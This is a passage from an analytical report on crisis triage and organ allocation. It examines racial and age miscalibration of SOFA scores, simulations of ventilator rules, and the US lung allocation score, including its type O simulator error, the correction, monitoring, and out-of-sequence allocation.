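| 4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 6 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 100 | 40 |

The AUC is 0.69 in both groups. But a score of 6 means a 20% risk of death in group X and a 10% risk in group Y, because everyone in Y scores two points higher than an equally ill person in X. A hospital that treats only patients with a score of 6 or less accepts 200 people from X and 100 from Y. It turns away 100 people in Y with a 20% risk while accepting 100 in X with the same risk. Pooling the groups lowers the AUC only to 0.66, so an auditor who checked only the AUC could easily miss the problem.

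*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports a similar pattern in real records. In a database covering many US hospitals, SOFA's AUC was between 0.77 and 0.79 for white, African American and Hispanic patients. But in many score bands, African American patients died less often than white patients with the same score. Hispanic patients also died less often than white patients, though the difference was smaller.

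### Audits of SOFA by race

One large audit designed around triage plans is by Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. They studied 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and white patients at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median SOFA score was 4 in both groups, so comparing typical scores would have revealed nothing. These are the death rates in the bands that the first Pittsburgh framework used:

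| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–8 | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Only the differences in the first two bands are statistically significant. When Miller and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, Black patients had 35% lower odds of death than white patients in the top-priority band and 22% lower odds in the lowest-priority band. The evidence that SOFA overestimates Black patients' risk is therefore strongest at low scores, which most patients have.

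To estimate how many Black patients would miss out on treatment, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients until those who qualified had the same odds of death as the white patients who qualified, which took two points. In a severe shortage, when only the top Pittsburgh band gets treatment, Black patients would qualify in another 2,601 stays with the higher cut-off, or 15.6% of all stays by Black patients.

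That figure probably overstates the harm. The published counts imply that 9.4% of those 2,601 stays ended in death, compared with 11.1% among white patients with the same scores (6 and 7) and 3.8% among white patients in the top band. Raising the cut-off for Black patients equalises the average risk of those who qualify, but it puts a Black patient with a score of 7 ahead of a white patient with a score of 6 who may be no more likely to die.

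A second audit, by Ashana and colleagues, covered Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA again overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation, 9.4% of all Black patients were wrongly denied the highest priority.

Evidence from the pandemic is harder to interpret. In *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines*, Mills quotes an article by Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya that cites average SOFA scores of 9.2 for Black patients and 7.5 for white patients. Ranking by SOFA alone gave ventilators to 44% of the Black patients and 54% of the white patients. These figures show that Black patients would lose priority, but not whether the score was wrong, since their higher scores would be accurate if they were sicker.

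*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* comes closer to answering that. Black patients with COVID-19 in one large health system had higher scores than white patients but did not die significantly more often. By contrast, *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no significant link between race and priority among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues object that this study compared priority but not survival, so it could not have detected the bias they found.

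In spring 2020, six Boston-area hospitals scored their intensive care patients in case ventilators ran out, but never had to use the scores. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed 498 of these patients. The Massachusetts score, which combined SOFA with other illnesses or life expectancy, put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients. Its AUC was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for white patients. Tests of calibration found no significant error in either group, but with only 79 Black patients, they could have missed a moderate error in that group.

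If the Boston score was accurate, Black patients ranked lower because they were more seriously ill, which Riviello and colleagues link to the effects of racism on health. Better prediction would not fix that disparity, because even an accurate score, which meets the plan's own standard, passes on the effects of earlier disadvantage. A miscalibrated score fails that standard, because some people are turned away who are as likely to survive as those accepted.

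### Creatinine and other causes

The kidney component is the most likely source of the miscalibration. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with equal kidney scores. Black patients had higher odds of death than white patients with equal clotting scores, and the difference was not significant for the other four organ systems.

SOFA gives the same points for stable chronic kidney disease as for sudden kidney failure, which may be far more dangerous. In Miller and colleagues' data, 20.4% of Black patients' stays and 11.9% of white patients' stays involved a history of kidney disease.

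The racial difference persisted when Miller and colleagues excluded patients on dialysis, so kidney disease does not fully explain it. The Black patients were also nearly eight years younger on average, and SOFA ignores age. White patients more often had limits on their treatment, such as do-not-resuscitate orders, which raises their death rate at any score. The difference remained in separate analyses that adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, or included only patients receiving full treatment. Miller and colleagues suggest that long-term hardship may alter how the body responds to critical illness, but they could not test this with their data.

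### Accuracy in COVID-19 patients

SOFA's errors by age are much larger than its errors by race. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022. They sampled the records so that 90% of admissions involved COVID-19. They fitted their models on data from 12 hospitals and tested them on data from the other ten, where SOFA had an AUC of 0.54. New York's three SOFA tiers had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

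In the test hospitals, SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. It predicted 14% for patients over 80, and 31% died. Hermsen and colleagues therefore propose a score that adds age:

SOFA + age score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 40-year-old with a SOFA score of 11 gets 16.7 and ranks ahead of a 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 6, who gets 19.5. Adding age raised the AUC in the test hospitals to 0.62, which is still weak. It also lowered predicted mortality for Black patients from 13.6% to 13.4%, slightly closer to the 12.0% who died.

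Some of the effect of age may reflect choices about treatment, since older patients or their families may decide sooner to stop it, and Hermsen and colleagues counted a transfer to hospice as a death. A model that learns from those decisions would rank every older patient lower, including those who would have wanted to continue treatment.

### Testing protocols against their stated aims

The number of people a whole protocol would save depends on its score bands, its tie-breaks and the size of the shortage as well as on the score, so an audit of the score alone cannot show it. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) tested whether protocols achieve their stated ethical aims. For example, New York's guideline is meant to maximise survival to discharge, and Maryland's to balance short-term and long-term survival.

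Herington and colleagues used 3,707 admissions of patients on ventilators in Rochester, New York. To simulate having one ventilator for every two patients, they paired patients at random, gave the ventilator to the one the rule ranked higher, and assumed the other died. Patients who got a ventilator lived or died as they had in reality. They repeated this 1,000 times for each rule and compared the survivors, and the years they could expect to live, with the results of a lottery.

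| Rule | Extra lives per 1,000 patients | Extra life-years per 1,000 patients | Extra lives per 1,000 Black patients | Extra lives per 1,000 Hispanic patients | Extra lives per 1,000 white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado, 2020 (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| SOFA, full scale | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
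| New York, 2015 | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland, 2021 | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Maryland's rule did the worst job of meeting its own aims. Its penalty for patients likely to die within a year should favour long-term survival, but in the simulation the rule saved fewer lives than New York's and barely more life-years. However, the simulation identified these patients from diagnoses in their records, and a doctor's judgement might have worked better.

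All the rules fell well short of a perfect forecast, which would have saved about 100 more lives per 1,000 patients than the lottery because it would waste a ventilator only when both patients in a pair were going to die. The differences between rules were smaller in a milder shortage. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, choosing the youngest first saved about five more lives per 1,000 than the lottery.

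Herington and colleagues found that the rules that saved more lives generally also saved more life-years. This weakens the practical case for treating the two aims as conflicting when choosing a rule, but it does not settle a choice between two patients with equal chances of surviving, such as G and J in the earlier example.

The racial pattern was the opposite of the one in the audits. Black patients in Rochester had slightly lower SOFA scores than white patients when they went on a ventilator, and most of the rules favoured them. Herington and colleagues suspect that sicker Black patients may have gone to the city's other hospital system. So an audit of national data may not show what a rule would do in a particular hospital.

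New York's rule distributed its benefits most evenly. Herington and colleagues say that choosing it for that reason would be "levelling down", because Black and Hispanic patients would give up large gains while white patients gained little. This description fits best when the alternative is the full SOFA scale, which saves 25 more Black patients per 1,000 and about one fewer white patient. It fits less well when the alternative is the youngest-first rule, because New York's rule saves nine more white patients per 1,000 than that rule does.

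This simulation did not allow hospitals to take ventilators away from patients, but *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) did, using data from 674 patients in a New York hospital system at the peak of the spring 2020 surge. Over 15 days, the state's rule would have withheld or withdrawn ventilators from about 164 people. In reality, 44.4% of them survived, compared with 34.8% of the newly intubated patients who would have received the reallocated machines. The difference could be chance (p = 0.06), but even if the survival rates were equal, reallocating the ventilators would not have saved more lives.

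The problem was mostly how the rule reassesses patients. Nearly half of those who lost a ventilator had been on one for at least a week and had either a middling score or a low score that was not improving. The rule treats a lack of improvement as a bad sign, yet 60.6% of these patients survived. Walsh and colleagues tried sorting the lowest-priority group by current SOFA score instead. More people lost ventilators (about 188), but only a quarter of them, about 47 people, would have survived, compared with 73 under the original rule. They designed and tested this change on the same patients, so it may work less well elsewhere.

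In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation they built to compare eight rules day by day, including a lottery and first-come, first-served, but they have not yet published the results. They used SOFA bands for the Pittsburgh framework because they could not use records to reproduce the 2021 version's mortality estimates. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* likewise tested the framework's original version because the revised one was hard to apply to records. Assessing patients individually protects them from crude categories but makes a rule harder to test in advance.

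### What the remedies gain and cost

The simplest fix is to leave creatinine out of SOFA. Ashana and colleagues found that this reduced the miscalibration by race, and Colorado adopted a modified SOFA in 2021 to address the same problem. But the score would then ignore sudden kidney failure, which is a sign of danger, so ventilators could go to patients who are less likely to live. Capping the kidney points would keep some of that information. Scoring only the rise above a patient's usual creatinine would be more precise, but people who seldom saw a doctor may have no earlier blood test for comparison. Hospitals had the same problem when they tried to restore lost waiting time for kidneys.

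Separate cut-offs by race would correct scores on average, but they would give a Black patient with healthy kidneys two points of leeway for a distortion that never affected them. Hermsen and colleagues think that practical, political and legal obstacles rule out using race at all. A more generous cut-off for everyone avoids those obstacles. Miller and colleagues estimate that the share of Black patients wrongly left out in a severe shortage falls from 15.6% under Pittsburgh's top band to 6.5% under Maryland's, which extends to a score of 8. But a wider band treats people with different risks alike, and there may not be enough ventilators for everyone in it.

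Adjusting for disadvantage deals with the inequality that remains even when a score is accurate. Pittsburgh does this by subtracting points. A hospital could also reserve some beds for people from disadvantaged areas and rank patients only within each category, as Miller and colleagues describe. Reserving beds may save fewer lives if the beds go to patients with worse chances of survival, and it depends on addresses correctly identifying disadvantaged people. In Boston, patients from socially vulnerable areas did not have significantly worse priority scores than others.

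Using age in a triage score has the best evidence for saving lives, but it gives older people lower priority. In Rochester, white patients also gained less from it than from New York's rule. Federal guidance makes an exception that lets hospitals use age in place of something they cannot practically measure, and Hermsen and colleagues argue that predicting short-term survival qualifies. This is more convincing than applying the exception to an age tie-break, because here age helps predict who will live. No court has tested the guidance.

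A new model might predict better than any corrected version of SOFA. In a debate reported in CHEST Physician, Randy Wax, a critical care specialist, argued that hospitals sharing data could quickly develop scores suited to a new disease. Chenell Donadee, who defended the existing scores, replied in effect that some evidence is better than none. There are no data on a new disease when the first patients arrive, and Hermsen and colleagues doubt that public health agencies would trust a complicated model. A more accurate model also may not be equally well calibrated for every group. LAPS2, the score that the later Pittsburgh framework suggests, still overestimated deaths among Black patients.

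A lottery for everyone avoids all these errors but gives up whatever the score can predict. Riviello and colleagues simulated one for 244 ventilated patients. In a severe shortage, the lottery led to 88 additional deaths and the Massachusetts score to 76, a difference that could be due to chance. In a mild shortage, the lottery led to 23 and the score to 8. No racial group consistently did better under the lottery. Fewer lives are lost if the lottery is held only among patients in the same band. In Rochester, New York's tiers with a lottery inside each saved 3.5 fewer lives per 1,000 than the full SOFA scale. The less accurate the score, the fewer lives are lost by replacing it with a lottery, and with an AUC of 0.54 the loss would be very small.

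### Whether SOFA-2 changes the findings

The 2025 revision of SOFA, SOFA-2, was not designed to fix these problems. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that its AUC in the original validation was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the old score. SOFA-2 still gives maximum kidney points for dialysis, so it would penalise people who have been on dialysis for years.

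*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the new score on 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital. The AUC was 0.79 for Black patients and 0.77 for white patients. Among patients whose race the hospital had recorded, calibration varied only modestly, and the largest error was for Hispanic patients, whose odds of death were about 23% lower than predicted. These results are more encouraging than the audits of the old score, but Ellen and colleagues did not calculate the old score for the same patients, so the improvement may be due to the hospital rather than to SOFA-2.

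Errors by age remain in SOFA-2. Patients aged 18 to 44 had odds of death about 36% lower than it predicted, and those aged 75 or over had odds about 48% higher. The AUC was 0.85 in the younger group and 0.72 in the older one.

The results by race also have a large gap, because the hospital had no recorded race for 14.3% of patients. Of these patients, 14.1% died, nearly double the overall rate, and SOFA-2 substantially underestimated their risk. If they belonged disproportionately to one racial group, the calibration for that group could look quite different.

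## Simulating a rule before use and monitoring it afterwards

Nobody has been able to compare the simulations of ventilator rules with a real shortage. Organ rules are easier to check because the OPTN holds national records on donors, candidates and offers. Analysts can try a new rule on past data, then compare their forecast with what happens once the rule is in use. For the lung score introduced in March 2023, some of the forecasts were close and one was badly wrong.

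### How an allocation simulator works

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients built the simulator that the lung committee used. A run has five steps:

1. The program replays events from the records in order, as candidates join the list and donors become available.
2. For each donor, it should remove incompatible candidates, and it ranks the rest by the rule being tested.
3. It works down the ranking and decides at random whether each hospital accepts, using probabilities estimated from past offers.
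4. The first candidate whose hospital accepts gets the organ, and a statistical model estimates how long that person survives. The others keep waiting, and some die.
5. At the end, the program counts transplants and deaths, overall and by group.

Analysts run the simulation several times and average the results. They have to model survival, as in the UK liver simulation, because someone who received an organ in reality may not receive one under the new rule.

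Suppose a lung is available for three candidates, K, L and M, whose hospitals would accept it with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 40%. These are the chances that each candidate receives it:

| | Old order: K, L, M | New order: M, L, K | New order, but M's hospital accepts only 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 30% | 9% | 12% |
| L | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| M | 14% | 40% | 20% |
| Nobody | 21% | 21% | 28% |

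The last column illustrates the simulator's main weakness, its assumption that hospitals and patients will behave as they did before. Under a new rule, M's hospital may receive offers from much farther away, and its surgeons may become more selective. If they do, most of M's predicted gain disappears, and the lung is more likely to go unused.

Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) warn that a simulation can validly be compared only with other simulations, not with reality. They also report the highest and lowest results from their ten runs, a range that is easy to mistake for a margin of error. Every run used the same donors and candidates, so the range reflects random variation within the model, not the chance that the model is wrong.

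Behaviour changed after the new lung score took effect in March 2023. *Lung Continuous Distribution Three Month Monitoring Report* (Weiss, Weibel and Mupfudze, 2023) compared the three months before the change with the three months after. The number of registrations with an exception request rose from 38 to 120, partly because candidates could now seek exceptions for several factors at once. The median position of the candidate who accepted a lung moved from 7th to 14th on the match run. The median time from the first electronic offer to when surgeons clamp the donor's main artery, just before removing the organs, rose from 28.6 to 31.4 hours.

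### Forecasts and outcomes for the lung score

The OPTN's monitoring reports can be roughly compared with the forecast for the version it adopted. The observed rates below come from the one-year report, OPTN (2024), and the number of transplants from the six-month report, OPTN (2023). Medical Xpress (2024) quotes the type O figures from the six-month report, and the distances are from Weiss and colleagues.

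| Measure | Forecast, old rule and new score | Observed, before and after March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the list | 435, 260 (over two years) | 24, 17 per 100 patient-years, including removals as too sick |
| Transplants | 5,056, 5,064 (over two years) | 1,387, 1,543 (over six months, lung only) |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years | 177, 160 | 281, 327 |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195, 353 | 193, 344 (over three months) |
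| Type O candidates | 154, at least 184 transplants per 100 patient-years | 646, 601 transplants (over six months) |

The forecast for distance was almost exact. Deaths fell by 29%, compared with a predicted 40%, though the two figures measure deaths differently. The transplant rate rose, whereas the simulation had predicted a fall. A simulator that replays old donors cannot account for an increase in supply, and the real rate was already far above the simulated one before the new score was introduced. The forecast for type O candidates was wrong because of an error in the simulation itself.

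HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* states that six-month survival after transplant was the same before and after the change, which is consistent with the simulation. Six months is too short to show whether counting five-year survival in the score has helped anyone live longer.

In *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Valapour, Masotti and colleagues count 3,375 adult lung transplants in 2024, a record and 326 more than in 2023. Deaths before transplant fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 but rose to 16.2 in 2024. Valapour and colleagues suggest that the new score quickly got lungs to the sickest people already waiting, which left a healthier list for a while and made the 2023 death rate unusually low. This is plausible, but a fading benefit would produce the same two figures. The longer trend is more encouraging for the sickest candidates,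 those expected to live less than 210 days of the next year without a transplant. Their death rate fell by 37% between 2015 and 2024, even as they grew from 17% to 26% of the list.

The lung committee discussed the two-year monitoring report in May 2025. The vice chair was encouraged that the committee's goals were being met, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). Members also noticed that candidates with diseases of the lung's blood vessels were more likely than others to die or become too sick for a transplant, even after a review board had granted them an exception. The score may therefore underestimate how urgent their cases are. These candidates include people with pulmonary hypertension, the condition Miriam Holman had when she sued in 2017.

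The largest reported improvement comes from a Columbia University study of 24,368 patients listed since February 2015. ConsultantLive's *Lung Transplant Waitlist Outcomes Improved After 2023 Allocation System Change* gives the share who died or left the list because their condition had deteriorated:

| Period | All patients | Most urgent 5% when listed |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2017 (local areas first) | 11.2% | 34.5% |
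| November 2017 to March 2023 (250-mile circle) | 8.4% | 22.2% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 (new score) | 4.1% | 6.5% |

HealthDay's *Use of composite allocation score for lung transplant wait list improves outcomes* (2025) describes a retrospective cohort study in which Raddawi and colleagues compared existing records from three periods. After adjustment, the risk of death or removal from the wait list was 2.1 times as high in the middle period as under the new composite allocation score, and 4.8 times as high for the most urgent 5%.

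### How much credit the score deserves

All these studies compare one period with another, and other things changed between those periods besides the ranking. Hospitals recovered lungs from many more donors, especially older donors and those whose hearts had stopped. With more lungs, fewer people would die waiting under almost any rule. The adult transplant rate more than tripled between 2013 and 2024, and much of that rise came before the new score took effect. Deaths and removals in the Columbia figures were also falling before 2023.

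The patients changed as well. New drugs greatly reduced the number of people with cystic fibrosis who needed a transplant, while the rest of the list became older and sicker. The middle period in the Columbia study also includes the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. The last group joined the list over only one year, so some of its members may have had less time to die or deteriorate. For this reason, the adjusted ratios are safer evidence than the raw percentages.

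Still, the score probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. More donors or better medical care would be expected to help patients at every level of urgency, but the improvement was much larger among the most urgent, who gain most when a lung can be sent past a less urgent local candidate. The comparison cannot show how much each change to the scoring contributed, because the OPTN removed the distance zones, changed the weights and extended the survival forecast to five years on the same day.

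### What happened to candidates with blood type O

People with type O blood can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs are compatible with everyone. The old rule protected type O candidates by generally offering lungs first to people with the donor's blood type, as OPTN (2023) explained in its proposal for a correction. The new score dropped that preference and relied on points instead.

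The original table gave type O candidates only about 0.4 more points than type A candidates, which was far too few. The difference was equivalent to about 30 extra days of predicted survival after the transplant. A type A candidate with slightly longer predicted survival could therefore receive a type O lung, despite also being able to use a type A lung.

In the first three months, transplants for type O recipients fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type rose. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) adds that the median wait lengthened for type O candidates and shortened for others, and that type O candidates had become more urgent than others by the time they received lungs. Over six months, type O candidates received 601 transplants, compared with the roughly 720 they would have received if they had kept their earlier share of a growing total.

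The OPTN found the fall through its first scheduled monitoring report, dated July 13, 2023, four months after launch. According to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, analysts then discovered that the simulations had predicted the opposite because the simulator had not screened out incompatible blood types, which is part of the second step. Type O candidates in the simulation could therefore receive lungs from any donor.

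Ten repetitions could not reveal this, because each contained the same mistake, but a simple check might have. The score originally gave type O candidates 0.455 out of a possible 5 points, which on its own curve for hard-to-match candidates corresponds to someone who can accept half of all donors. Type O recipients could therefore make up at most about half of all recipients, even if nobody else got a type O lung, yet their share in the simulations was slightly over 51%.

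The error also weakens the other forecasts. Letting any lung go to any candidate makes it easier to reach the most urgent one each time, so the simulations probably overstated how many deaths the new score would prevent. Comparisons between the six versions of the score are less affected because the same error applied to all six. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues published a correction to their paper in 2024.

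### The correction and its effects

The OPTN took public comments for two weeks, and its board approved new point values on September 22, 2023. The new values took effect on September 27, and type O candidates received the full 5 points.

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared adult candidates in the 201 days before the correction with those in the 201 days after it. The study adjusted for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. The transplant rate rose by 29% for type O candidates and did not change significantly for the other blood types.

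They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start, holding the total number of transplants fixed to separate the effect of the ranking from changes in donor supply. Type O candidates would have received about 58 more transplants and had 4.6 fewer deaths, while candidates with types A and B would have had 4.8 more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105. By this estimate, the error shifted deaths from candidates with types A and B to those with type O without increasing the overall number. The case for correcting it therefore rests on fairness, since equally ill candidates should not have different chances because of their blood type.

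The estimate is exploratory and assumes that the corrected score did not change how many lungs hospitals used, and that any change in the effect of blood type came from the new points. Lyden and colleagues repeated the main comparison using only the first four months of each period, before a rise in type O donors in early 2024, and found much the same effect on transplant rates.

The correction also had the unintended effect of narrowing the gap between tall and short candidates, though tall candidates still received transplants faster. In a composite score, changing the points for one factor changes how much all the others matter, so a committee that corrects one group's position needs to recheck everyone else's.

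The episode became a public dispute in 2024. ArcaMax carried a story about a group of transplant surgeons who called it "deeply troubling" and criticised the OPTN for releasing too little information. The OPTN had explained the error in its September 2023 policy notice, but few patients read them, and a type O candidate who had waited through that summer had good reason to expect a more direct explanation.

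### The gap that remained in 2025

In 2024, type O candidates still had the lowest transplant rate, at 271 per 100 patient-years, compared with 908 for type AB. Lyden and colleagues found that, even after adjusting for urgency, type O candidates received transplants at about half the rate of type A candidates. The adjustment matters because part of the gap might be harmless if the groups differed in how ill they were.

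The lung committee returned to the problem in October 2025 and compared the two years after the correction with the two years before the new score. The minutes, OPTN (2025), record that transplant rates rose for every blood type, but least for type O, so the relative gap widened. Deaths on the list fell significantly for types O and B. The share of candidates who eventually received a transplant differed little between blood types, so type O candidates were mostly still getting lungs, but after a longer wait.

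The clearest sign of unfairness was where type O lungs went. According to the May minutes, about 14.5% went to people with other blood types, and the October analysis found that some of these recipients were not especially urgent cases. Giving a type O lung to a type A patient who could have waited for another donor is much harder to defend than giving it to one who is dying.

In new simulations, the committee varied the weight on blood type from 0% to 50%. A higher weight narrowed the gap but did not close it, while total deaths and median distance hardly changed. Adjusting the rating scale as well could narrow the gap further. Changing only the scale would achieve little, because type O candidates already had all 5 points and the best available scale would just take away type A candidates' points. An earlier idea in OPTN (2025) was to give candidates up to 10 points based on their projected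 access to donors, using blood type and height together.

The October meeting also showed that it can be hard to tell what a simulation assumes. A HRSA representative said the results assumed that hospitals and procurement organizations were following the allocation policy, when some were not. A presenter replied that the model was trained on records that included departures from the match run, so their effects were already in the results. But the model did not represent those departures separately, so it could not yet predict what would happen to type O candidates if departures became rarer.

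*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review published in February 2026, still listed type O candidates among those at a disadvantage, along with people who have many antibodies.

### An untested software change in the United Kingdom

When NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes in the UK in September 2019, an untested change released with them altered the match run for livers. A correct simulation would not have prevented this. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change days later.

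No committee had decided to rank liver patients differently, so there was no new liver policy to simulate. Catching this kind of mistake requires testing the software itself. Before any release, engineers can run a set of past donors through the old and new versions and compare the lists. If the release concerns only kidneys, every liver list should be identical. Similarly, checking the lung simulator's output for incompatible transplants would have caught the type O error before the committee saw the results.

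### What a monitoring plan should fix in advance

The plan for the lung score scheduled reports after three months, after six months and then annually for three years. It named key outcomes, including deaths before and after transplant, how much those deaths varied, and the distance between hospitals. The schedule is the main reason the OPTN found the type O problem within months.

The same records can support different conclusions depending on which outcome is measured. In October 2025, type O candidates appeared nearly equal to other candidates by the share who received a transplant, but far behind by the transplant rate. A committee that chooses its measure after seeing the results can pick the one that supports the conclusion it prefers. The plan should specify in advance which measure will determine whether the rule is working, and for whom.

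Subgroups need the same care. The published list of metrics included antibodies, height, age and diagnosis but not blood type, although the analysts did report transplants by blood type. Broad categories can also hide problems. Since 2023, candidates under 150 cm have received transplants faster than those between 150 and 160 cm, probably because the score's steep height curve gives most of the points to the very shortest. The slightly taller group had the highest death rate of any height group in 2024. Some groups are too small for statistics. Fewer than ten past living donors joined the lung list in the first 18 months, so somebody has to review each case individually.

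A threshold sets how bad a result must be before anyone has to respond. Type O recipients' share of transplants fell from 46% to 35% in the first three months. If the fall was steady, six weeks of data would have shown a drop that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. But a committee that checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even when nothing is wrong. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for investigating and a higher one for changing the rule.

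Finally, the plan should name who must act and by when. As HRSA describes the lung plan, the committee "can propose further changes" if it finds unintended consequences, but it isn't required to. In 2023 the OPTN took 76 days to go from the monitoring report to the correction, which is fast for a national policy, but type O candidates were at a disadvantage throughout. NHS Blood and Transplant could act within days because it only had to remove a change, whereas the OPTN had to design new points. A plan could shorten that delay by including a fallback approved before launch, such as a temporary return to offering lungs first to people with the donor's blood type, and by giving a named official the power to use it.

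The duty to act should also cover later changes to the rule. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objects that the OPTN implemented the 2026 change to the lung score before completing additional modelling that the lung committee had requested.

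## Handling exceptions, skipped patients and changes to the rule

A committee can learn little from monitoring a rule that hospitals and procurement organizations are working around. A hospital can change something that raises a patient's priority under the formula, such as the patient's treatment. A procurement organization can pass over the candidates at the top of the match run and give the organ to somebody lower down, which the OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. Both happen in the United States, and in November 2025 concern about skipped patients led the OPTN's board to change the lung score against its lung committee's advice.

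### Treatments that raise a heart candidate's rank

The US liver score relies mostly on blood tests, but the OPTN ranks heart candidates mainly by the treatment they are receiving. Since October 2018 it has sorted adults into six statuses. A patient on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs can qualify for status 1. A patient with a balloon pump, threaded into the main artery to help the heart, can qualify for status 2. Patients who depend on intravenous drugs usually get status 3 or 4. The reasoning is that doctors use riskier treatments only on sicker patients, so a patient's treatment indicates how urgently they need a transplant.

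That holds only while doctors choose treatments for medical reasons, and the ranking gives them another reason. Suppose ten equally ill patients at ten hospitals are all on drugs at status 4. One hospital inserts a balloon pump, and its patient moves ahead of the other nine. If the other hospitals follow, the ten patients have equal priority again, but each now has a device that can cause bleeding or infection. This can happen without anyone lying, because many patients are borderline cases for whom either treatment is defensible, and a doctor who wants the best for one of them will lean towards the one that brings a heart sooner.

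William Parker and colleagues looked for this effect in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (2020), which compared candidates listed shortly before and shortly after the 2018 change. Hospitals listed more patients with balloon pumps and fewer on drugs alone, and more candidates than expected were listed at status 2. Requests for exceptions also rose. Heart patients probably didn't become so much sicker within a year, so the new incentives are the most likely explanation, though some of the extra pumps may have been medically justified.

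The OPTN has since tightened the criteria for status 2, so hospitals generally have to show that drugs were not enough. This helps, but the hospital still supplies the evidence. Exceptions are harder to police because they exist to let a doctor argue that the standard criteria leave something out, as they do for some liver cancer patients. When exceptions become common, the published criteria no longer determine much of the order in which patients are ranked.

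The lung score is partly open to the same pressure. Its forecast of survival without a transplant uses how much oxygen a patient needs and whether the patient is on a ventilator, according to the policy text in the OPTN's paper on the 2026 change.

### Why procurement organizations skip candidates

A HRSA representative told the lung committee in November 2025 that one in five organs had been allocated out of sequence in 2024, and that about 90% of patients on the waiting list had been affected at some point. The share for lungs was about 15%, according to the OPTN's minutes. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* also lists rising allocation out of sequence among the problems that have emerged since the 2023 lung score. Trends for individual organs are harder to compare. A board member asked for figures by organ in June 2026 to help judge the lung change, and HRSA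 replied that they were still in development (OPTN, 2026).

The 90% figure needs careful reading because one organ that goes far down the list can pass over dozens of people, and many of their surgeons would have refused it anyway. A committee member asked for data on whether being skipped raises a candidate's risk of dying or becoming too sick for a transplant, but the minutes record no answer.

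Coordinators usually skip candidates because of time. The first candidate's hospital has an hour to answer an offer of lungs, and each later candidate's hospital has 30 minutes. If they all use their full time, reaching the 20th candidate takes ten and a half hours. A procurement organization's representative estimated more than 11 hours, partly because coordinators place the heart before they start on the lungs. Meanwhile the donor's family is waiting and the donor hospital needs its operating room. A hospital may also accept the lungs and then refuse them just before or during surgery, when there is no time to go back through the list. The coordinator will then call a nearby hospital that is likely to accept.

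HRSA's representatives gave a less sympathetic explanation, suggesting that skipping may be a learned behaviour and that some organizations steer offers towards hospitals that usually accept. According to the OPTN's minutes of October 30, committee members thought a small number of procurement organizations accounted for most cases. If so, time pressure cannot fully explain the skipping, since every organization works under the same deadlines.

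Skipping benefits patients whose hospitals are nearby or quick to accept. The candidates they overtake lose an offer, and the loss is greatest for people who rarely get a compatible one, such as those with many antibodies. Skipping also limits what any allocation formula can achieve, because the weights a committee sets do not reliably influence who receives an organ allocated outside the match run.

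### Whether skipping saves organs from waste

The main defence of skipping candidates is that it gets organs to someone while they are still usable. One lung committee member thought a certain percentage of lungs had to be allocated out of sequence for this reason. The defence is very good when it is true, because a skipped candidate loses nothing if the lungs would otherwise have gone to nobody. But establishing that it is true requires knowing what would have happened if the coordinator had kept to the list.

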